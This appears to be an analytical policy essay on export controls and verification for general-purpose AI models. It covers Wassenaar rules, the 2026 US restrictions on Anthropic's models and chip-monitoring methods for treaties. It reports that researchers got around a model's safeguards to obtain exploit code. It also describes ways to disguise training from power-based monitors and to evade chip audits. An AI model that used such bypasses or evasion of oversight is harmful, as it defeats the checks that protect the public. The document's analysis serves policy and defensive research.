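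Security researchers do many of the same things for defensive reasons. They write code that exploits a flaw to prove it exists, and send that code to colleagues abroad. Industry and others objected when BIS first proposed an American version of the rule, and the members amended the controls in 2017. The current text exempts technology exchanged for "cyber incident response" or for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. It also exempts software that only delivers updates and does so with the owner's permission, and the definition leaves out debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

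BIS issued its rule in October 2021, eight years after the decision. It expected the narrower version to have minimal impact, but still asked for comments on possible harm to legitimate security work. The final controls are therefore workable partly because they cover little.

Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra can break into test networks, and what they do there can fairly be called "generation" of intrusion software. But the entry covers these general-purpose models only if their makers specially designed or modified them for that purpose. It would probably cover a harness that directs a model through attacks on other people's networks, and it might cover a model that someone had fine-tuned to write malware.

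Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how weak the design test is here. Moonshot took security data out of the training, which is about as clear a sign as a developer can give that a model was not designed for hacking, yet the model still solved most of Moonshot's hacking tasks. The members could replace the design test with a measured score, as they did for computers, and require a licence above a certain level. But the score would depend on the benchmark, the harness and the computing budget, so two laboratories might well get different scores for the same model. The licence requirement would also cover models that companies buy to find flaws in their own software, which is the kind of work the 2017 changes were meant to protect.

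The Munitions List separately covers software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations, including reconnaissance and command tools. Because this entry also depends on what the software was designed for, it would apply to the kind of attack software the start-up Twenty was hiring people to build, but not to the general-purpose models such software might use.

### Why influence tools have no entry

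The software entry in the Munitions List mentions offensive cyber operations but not influence operations. The reason can't be that the members control only weapons, because their Dual-Use List covers equipment for intercepting mobile phone calls.

The most likely explanation is technical. Intrusion software does something to a computer that an engineer can observe, such as hiding from an antivirus program. Software for an influence operation writes posts, schedules them and counts the replies, as does software that marketing departments buy. The Kenyan user who had Claude write praise for a minister used the same template for retail brands. The deception is in who is speaking and under what name, which the code doesn't show. Much of what propagandists produce is also lawful speech, and many member governments would be reluctant to require export licenses for it.

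An entry might still be possible for one part of influence work. It could borrow from the definition of intrusion software and cover programs specially designed to run large numbers of false accounts while evading a platform's checks. Companies do sell such programs across borders. For example, a company in Türkiye, a Wassenaar member, sold the Malaysian election platform. But the entry would leave out the general-purpose model that writes the posts, and customers could use a model to write their own account-running software, as they do with malware.

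Britain's broad clause on software designed for military use might cover a propaganda system built for an army, but it would not cover one built for a political party, an advertising agency or a nominally private company like the Internet Research Agency.

### Answers as exports

A model's answers are much easier to classify than the model, because each answer concerns a particular subject. A design for a missile guidance system falls under the same controls whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The US rules for technical data about defence articles (ITAR) and for dual-use technology (EAR) both define what they control by its content, not its author.

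The article describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who had classified items for the State Department. They questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of defence articles, asking plainly and without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that the testers thought likely to qualify as controlled technical data. The test shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct, and the institute kept the categories secret to avoid guiding others, which also prevents outsiders from checking its judgements.

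If an answer is an export, the article concludes that responsibility probably falls on the company that built the model and gave the user access, because the user abroad is the recipient. Civil liability under American export law is strict, so the company can be liable without intending or knowing about the export, even if the user tricked the model. This reading raises the question of whether Anthropic made an unlicensed export when Claude wrote guidance software for the missile builders in northern Yemen, although the company later banned them.

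The companies' natural defence is that their models learned from public text. Just Security gives several reasons why this may fail. A model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. ITAR also recognises only certain channels of publication, such as libraries and bookshops, so some material on the open web may not count as public. An answer sent to one person is not a publication either. If the model would give anyone the same answer, a company could reply that the information is available to the public in practice. The agencies have issued no guidance that settles the point.

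Compliance would be very hard even with guidance. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it. Sending a document to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence. Showing it to a South African in the United States may count as an export to South Africa, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. A chatbot cannot reliably tell its user's location or citizenship. If a developer blocked everything that might fall under the rules, engineers would lose help with aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing, while users of Chinese models would face no such limits.

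The rule about foreigners inside the country also affects the developers' own staff, many of whom are foreign nationals working with unreleased models that may have fewer safeguards. The companies could copy universities and defence contractors, which use technology control plans to log access, screen personnel and train staff. Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and consider what foreign models can already provide.

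Applying export controls to a model's answers would restore some of the separation between military, cyber and influence work that a general-purpose model removes. An answer about missile guidance falls under missile controls, and an explanation of how to make malware evade antivirus software may fall under the controls on technology for developing intrusion software. Propaganda remains outside the controls, because a social media post is not technical data about a listed item. Answers from open-weight models, which the article does not cover, also remain outside, because a user who runs the weights on a local computer receives nothing from abroad when the answer appears.

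### SIPRI's proposals

SIPRI makes four suggestions, and they differ in how much they would change for general-purpose models.

States could publish guidance on when a model, its data or its algorithms count as "required" or "specially designed or modified". This is the easiest step, and each government can take it alone. It would help companies judge whether fine-tuning on army documents has turned their product into a military one. For an unmodified general-purpose model, the guidance would probably confirm that no licence is needed.

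States could also add list entries for particular AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters for the software and training data. Such entries suit specialised systems but would do little to control a general-purpose model that can also match faces or accounts, unless the parameters were based on what a model can do rather than what it was designed for.

Another proposal is that states name the end uses that should trigger controls, with the strictest treatment for some, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. The final one is to extend military end-use controls to certain high-risk countries and customers. Both would cover a general-purpose model, because neither depends on what its makers designed it for. SIPRI's extension would also close the gap left by controls that apply only where the UN has imposed an embargo.

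End-use controls require the exporter to know who the customer is and what the customer will do. Software can cross borders without going through customs, so SIPRI expects authorities to need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Customers also hide who they are, as Moonshot did with fraudulent accounts and the Moscow design bureau did by buying through third countries. An end-use rule would mostly deter companies from dealing openly with a foreign army. That would still be useful, because an army that wants a supported system on its own classified network has to deal openly with its supplier.

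The usual objection to broader rules is that they would harm ordinary trade, and SIPRI accepts much of it. Controls cannot cover every transfer of widely useful data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and commerce. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) adds a military objection. If governments restrict open-weight models, their own armed forces lose models that they can run on their own computers, fine-tune with secret data and maintain without depending on one supplier. CSIS called its evidence preliminary, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 has made dependence on a single supplier look like a real problem. CSIS also notes that governments restricted public-key cryptography during the Cold War but later lifted the restrictions, and that the technology now protects online banking.

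The other obstacle is getting states to agree. The Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any new entry, and users linked to the Russian state appear repeatedly in Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse records. The members still agree on routine updates, such as the 2025 changes on lasers and parachutes, perhaps because no country's war effort depends on them. They were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026. The European Union can add entries without Russia's consent, but neither body can bind China, where the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen publish their weights.

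## How the United States has controlled whole models since 2025

The United States can restrict its own companies' exports without the consent of the other Wassenaar members, and it has twice done so for entire AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule on the weights of the largest closed models, then dropped it four months later. In June 2026 the department sent a private letter to Anthropic, whose two strongest models then went offline for all users worldwide. Officials feared that the models could help hackers, but customers were also using them for ordinary software, research and office work.

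### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. It added entry 4E091 to the American control list, covering the weights of closed models whose training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. The "E" stands for technology, so BIS had classified these weights as technology rather than software. Developers who published their weights needed no licence. The law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), describes a control on certain closed models only.

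The exemption for open weights follows the usual treatment of published material. As a result, a company needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign ministry but not to publish them for everyone, including that ministry. This mattered less when the companies with the strongest models kept them closed. It would matter more now that AISI estimates the best open-weight model is only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking.

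BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. No company had to apply for a licence under the new entry, and when officials wanted to restrict a model a year later, the control list had no entry for models.

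### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them. Finishing in three months would take roughly 13,000 such chips running without a break. A run of that size leaves records in a data centre, so officials can check the number of operations without testing the model, and any two who count correctly will get the same answer. Benchmark scores, by contrast, depend on the test harness and the computing budget.

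The threshold also meant that BIS didn't have to choose which danger to guard against. Models trained with more computing power tend to be better at most things, so one limit could cover hacking, intelligence analysis and weapons research together. Controls on AI chips rest on the same reasoning. The 2025 rule sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to many of them. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists weapons development and cyber capabilities among the reasons for such limits. The same chips can train models for any of these uses, so officials don't need to know what the buyer intends. In this respect chip controls suit general-purpose models better than the Wassenaar design test does, but they also restrict universities and hospitals in the capped countries.

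However, computing power is a poor guide to some abilities. Hackenburg's team found that a small open-weight model with persuasion training was about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o, so a threshold set at the largest training runs would miss most of what an influence program needs. Distillation also weakens the measure, because a copy needs no large training run. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published the weights, controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidate is the chips needed to run the model.

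### June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

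Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

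Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, he required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

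According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The restriction covered every use by every foreigner, although the stated reason concerned foreign spies and the event behind it concerned hacking.

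The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. BIS has often sent such "is informed" letters to chip exporters, but they usually concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

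It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Even if the 2025 rule had survived, it would not have covered Fable 5's ordinary users, because they never receive the weights. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote access to software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

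Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that access amounts to a transfer because users can distil a model through its answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable version as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Distillation is a similar kind of laborious copying. The analogy looks sound to me up to a point, but distillation at the scale Moonshot attempted is much more productive than most reverse engineering.

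On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. He removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials knew who would be using it.

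OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June but objected in its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders. It received permission for a wide release in early July, after CAISI had tested the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

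| | January 2025 rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models above a classified hacking threshold, under the June order |
| Restricted act | Sending the weights abroad | Any access by a foreign person | Release before the government has had early access, if the developer agrees |
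| Published criteria | Yes | No | No |
| What became of it | Withdrawn before companies had to comply | Lifted after 18 days | Finished in August 2026 |

### Whether the risk justified the order

The government had good reason to worry about hacking. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. If someone had found a general way around them, anyone with an account could have used it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He says that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He describes the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

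The government's speed is also a point in its favour. BIS took eight years to turn the agreement on intrusion software into an American rule, and a process that slow would be useless against a model released to the public three days earlier. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic built a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases.

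Anthropic's tests make the danger look smaller. Weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore have obtained these particular results without Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban.

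These tests come from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, and they prove less than it suggests. They show that weaker models could produce everything in the Amazon report. The main dispute is whether someone could have extended the technique to draw out what only Mythos 5 can do, and the tests don't rule that out. Anthropic says the bypass was narrow and that no tester had found a general one. The government has published no evidence to the contrary. I think officials could reasonably have asked for a quick repair, but on the public evidence a worldwide ban went too far.

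### A licensing system without published rules

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an October Lawfare article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The June order rules out compulsory licences, but a developer now has strong reasons to act as if it needed one. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that does not take the order's voluntary path. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

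OpenAI's conduct supports this reading, since it limited a release it would have preferred to make widely and waited for official approval. But two cases in one month are a small sample, and OpenAI received a request, not an order. Nobody outside the government knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a description of the models it covers as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The June order had asked only for a measure of hacking ability. If the description is accurate, the government moved from measuring one dangerous skill to defining a category by the range of things a model can do. If the threshold still depends on hacking scores, it could miss a model that would be very useful to a propagandist.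 Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was far behind the leaders on AISI's cyber range but did best in persuasion experiments.

Several critics regard the June order as arbitrary. The Cato Institute (2026) considers it a failure to follow the rule of law, and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that approval now depended on an opaque, "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Two members of Congress from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had and whether he had judged every developer's models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review, and said that none was required.

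Some suspect that the lack of rules reflects a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against a simple vendetta, because it raised the same concern about a rival. It does not answer the complaint about standards, though, because a government acting on a real fear of hacking still treats companies arbitrarily if none of them can find out in advance what will trigger a ban. The 2025 rule was crude, but developers could read it and work out how it applied to them.

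### What the order took away

The members of Congress listed the fields that use such models, including cybersecurity, national defence, scientific research, healthcare and software development. All these fields lost access to Fable 5 because of a question about hacking. The licence requirement depended on nationality instead of use, so on paper it applied to a Canadian paralegal but not to an American criminal. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June.

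The controls hurt defenders more than most, but did not affect hackers who used Kimi or another foreign model. Mythos 5 was meant for defensive security work, and withdrawing it weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed a letter asking for the controls to end. Rozenshtein points out that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

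The ban lasted only 18 days, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, so the direct damage was probably modest. Some of the damage continues. Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Foreign buyers also learned that Washington can switch off an American model overnight. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites a technology industry source who said this would make them more hesitant to commit to American AI.

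Officials had narrower tools. They could have started with the 26 June list of approved organisations, which let defenders work while officials examined the public version. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish the technical features that worry it in a holding category on the control list, so that every developer would know the threshold.

Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last two, because it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials would still have had to decide how much weight to give each score.

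## Verifying limits on a model that also has civilian uses

Washington was able to take Fable 5 offline with a letter because Anthropic is an American company. To limit a model made in China or Russia, it would need an agreement, and each side would want to check that the other was complying.

Past arms control agreements have mostly limited things that inspectors can find and count. The INF Treaty of 1987, for example, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors counted the missiles, read their serial numbers and watched crews destroy them, as Hickey describes. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Nuclear inspectors can also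 track uranium by the detectable traces it leaves.

Inspectors have no reliable way to count copies of a model, and the copies carry no serial numbers. Kimi K3 has at least 2.7 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a single hard drive, and anyone with the drive can make a perfect copy. Inspectors who watched a government erase a model would learn nothing about copies elsewhere.

### Training, running and purpose

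An agreement could limit which models a state trains, which models it runs, or what it uses them for. Verifying a pause in the training of stronger models requires checking only training. Verifying a rule about targeting, hacking or propaganda requires checking what a model is used for, because the same model on the same chips also does work that the rule allows. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn such goals into concrete, checkable claims and finds that the available methods vary in maturity.

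| Method | Training | Running | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Where large runs could take place | Where copies could run | No | Feasible for new chips; location checks exist as prototypes |
| Measuring a chip's power use | Yes | Yes, but not which model | No | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Guarantees built into chips | Yes | Yes | Only if a machine can check the rule | Early design |
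| Tests under agreed conditions | No | No | Only what the model could do | In use, mainly on public models |
| Inspection of harness and data | No | At known sites | Yes | No agreed procedure |

### Checking training

Training a leading model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the withdrawn American rule, would take about 13,000 chips three months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find data centres by their cooling equipment when the sites exceed about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A 10^26-operation run at a single site would therefore probably be visible from orbit.

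To find smaller sites, inspectors would need to know where the chips went. Few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced chips, ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms supply the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think a register could track every new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but its search for large data centres located only 15 percent of the chips. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, inspectors would first lose the ability to find hidden sites.

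A register also has to show when a chip has moved. In one method, the chip answers messages from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond can't have come from more than 150 km away. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and Nvidia is developing its own.

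The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would require a check of this sort on exported AI chips. It passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The semiconductor industry's association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's own representatives told him they could meet them. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits at the buyer's premises instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move the chips first. Chemical weapons inspectors have a stronger power on paper, since they may visit any site in a member state at short notice, but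 no state has ever asked for such an inspection, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips are doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models, or did one of 25 other kinds of work. Each step of training ends with an update to the weights, which causes a short dip in power. A classifier used such patterns to distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

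Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as ordinary use. The disguise that was hardest to detect got past an improved classifier in 12 to 52 percent of recordings, depending on the model, and an extra rule cut that to 2 percent or less. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. These are good results, but they come from one chip in a laboratory, and an inspector would need lasting physical access to the machines. Chips also report their own power use, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses those readings to detect training. But the operator's software passes the readings on and could forge them.

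A more ambitious idea is to build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to prove claims about the chip's work, for example that it has taken no part in a training run above a certain size. Some versions would also refuse forbidden work. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed.

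Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for tampering. If *p* is the share sampled and *n* the number of altered devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a thousand, that is 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices but only about 10 percent for 100. Sampling would therefore work much better against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, than against a small unit that only wants to run a model.

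Nobody has yet built such guarantees to the standard a treaty would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the framework as being at an early design stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide means of halting training but acknowledges that hardware changes in particular are not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could get around checks on or beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and espionage could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

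The cost of monitoring can also limit how long an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a follower that cheated would need less than six months. As that time shrinks, each side must pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact months mean little. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn.

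### Checking whether a model is running

To monitor how a state runs a model, inspectors have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart (2025) call this difficult in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their most promising answer is to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watch that data centre closely. This could work for Fable 5, but not for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot has published.

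Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 fits in the memory of about 20 H200 chips. The smallest site that satellites reliably find is roughly 500 times that size. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of even eight H100s. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Their methods could eventually show that a state was serving a model to millions of people, but they could not detect a hacking unit with a few dozen chips.

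The check is easier at a site that a state has declared. Software can compute a short fingerprint from a model's weights, and changing any weight changes the fingerprint. Inspectors could confirm which model was there by comparing its fingerprint with the one the state had reported. But fine-tuning also changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether the model had been fine-tuned on tax law or on pictures of tanks.

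The distinction between training a model and running it may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that models can become more capable by using extra computing while they run, and through cheap adaptation after training. A treaty that limited only training would then miss a growing part of what it was meant to limit.

### Checking purpose

A power probe shows the same kind of work whether a chip is running a model to rank invoices or to rank targets. A register can show that the chip is in a ministry's data centre, but ministries also process invoices, so evidence of what the model is used for has to come from another source.

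Tests are one possible source of evidence. Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would examine one another's models under agreed conditions. It is named after the agreement that let states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 were a small step in this direction, although the examiners didn't need China's cooperation because the weights were public. Governments would be much less willing to share results for military models. Hickey notes that a result showing a model could spot mobile nuclear launchers would itself be sensitive. Tests also vary in quality, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model saw the questions during training.

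Even a perfect test would measure only what a model can do, not whether a particular customer is using it to attack someone. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network every time, and companies can buy it to protect their own networks. Agreed tests would therefore suit a rule against models above a certain level of ability much better than a rule against a use. The American framework of 2026 seems to be a rule of the first kind.

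The system around the model is better evidence of its purpose. Hickey points out that fine-tuning data reveals more about the owner's intentions than the general data used in the original training. An inspector who saw Maven's harness, with its marked detections and list of available aircraft, would have little doubt about what it was for. But the inspector would also learn which of the 179 data sources the Americans relied on, and so what they could and could not see. Vaynman and Volpe described this problem for widely used technologies.

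In principle, software could do the inspecting and report only its conclusions. Scher suggests having a model read all of an AI laboratory's code and report only possible violations. He doubts inspectors could be sure that the software had seen everything or that nobody had tricked it. Both doubts would apply to a military harness, which its owner could also rewrite after the inspectors left.

Aarne and Petrie consider putting their guarantee processors into weapons, for example to prove that a drone needs a human's approval. They acknowledge that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone drops packages or bombs. An owner might also swap in an unrestricted chip once a war began. They leave open whether anyone can translate arms control promises into rules that a machine can check. A rule requiring human approval could leave out much of what was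 promised, because a log can prove that an officer pressed a button but not that the officer first checked the evidence, which is where the failure occurred in Minab.

Limits on hacking and propaganda are no easier to verify. Breaking into a network is a legitimate security test if the owner asked for it, and the model takes the same steps either way. A post praising a minister is deceptive only if the person named as its author didn't write it. In both cases, the inspector needs facts about people and permissions that are not in the model or the chip. Rules for a single domain therefore depend on checking how the model is used, which is the least developed kind of verification.

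### A compute limit for military AI alone

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, propose a partial solution to this problem. Limits on computing power are controversial for general-purpose models because they would slow civilian work. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting only the computing power behind military AI, and building a tamper-resistant system to monitor it in every participating country. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely linked to particular dangers in military uses than in AI generally. They want researchers to test this on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning before anyone bases a treaty on it.

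A limit on military computing power is attractive because computing power can be measured and independent experts could agree on the measurement. But someone first has to decide which computing is military. The Pentagon has used Claude, ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, though their developers trained them mainly for commercial customers. If the limit counted that training, it would restrict civilian AI after all. If it excluded that training, the army would get most of its model's ability without using any of its allowance.

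An army can adapt a civilian model with very little computing. The Chinese researchers who made ChatBIT fine-tuned Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so if the model had 13 billion weights and the dialogues averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 6 × (13 × 10^9) × 10^8, or about 8 × 10^18 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second could finish in a little over two hours. The 2025 American threshold was about 13 million times higher, and no inspector could enforce a threshold low enough to catch this job.

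Fujimoto and Benz expect armed forces to put leading commercial models into existing military tools, which weakens the separation their proposal needs. The hypothesis also has problems, because small image detectors on drones can be dangerous with little computing power, and persuasion training can make up for a model's small size.

The proposal looks more promising as a limit on how many copies of a model an army can run at once. The Pentagon wants its own data centres under the AI Arsenal program, and inspectors could at least count the chips at such sites. But a state could also rent capacity from the commercial companies that already serve its classified networks. Military-only limits would work best if armies trained separate models from scratch, but the large savings from sharing a commercial model give them little reason to.

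### Limiting weapons instead of models

Hickey, by contrast, thinks the INF Treaty worked because both sides considered intermediate-range missiles destabilising and were confident that they could identify them. Inspecting data centres might one day play a similar role for AI, but he doubts that inspectors could confirm which model a weapon runs, since its owner can easily change the software. He therefore suggests limiting the missiles, drones and other platforms that a model might control, or updating existing agreements to account for what AI adds to those platforms.

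A cap on launchers limits something inspectors can see, and they don't have to decide what a model is for. The cap applies whichever model plans the strike. Both sides could also keep their commercial models, which would be expensive to limit because of their economic value.

Some weapons would still be hard to limit, notably drones, which fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could convert a large civilian fleet to military use. Limits on numbers also don't restrict quality, so an army with the permitted number of missiles could still choose its targets faster and strike more of them.

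The larger gap is that hacking and propaganda have no platform comparable to a missile launcher. Both run on ordinary computers, and much propaganda reaches its audience through social media accounts. Hickey's approach could preserve arms control over some of the weapons used in targeting, but it would do little to limit hacking or propaganda.

### Company records as evidence

A model's developer may have records that show purpose directly, because people who use the model on the developer's servers tell it what they want. Governments have often had to work out what missiles an armed group possessed from the wreckage left by an attack. Anthropic's records on the missile builders in northern Yemen covered a failed test and plans for missiles that the group had not fielded, which wreckage from attacks could not have revealed.

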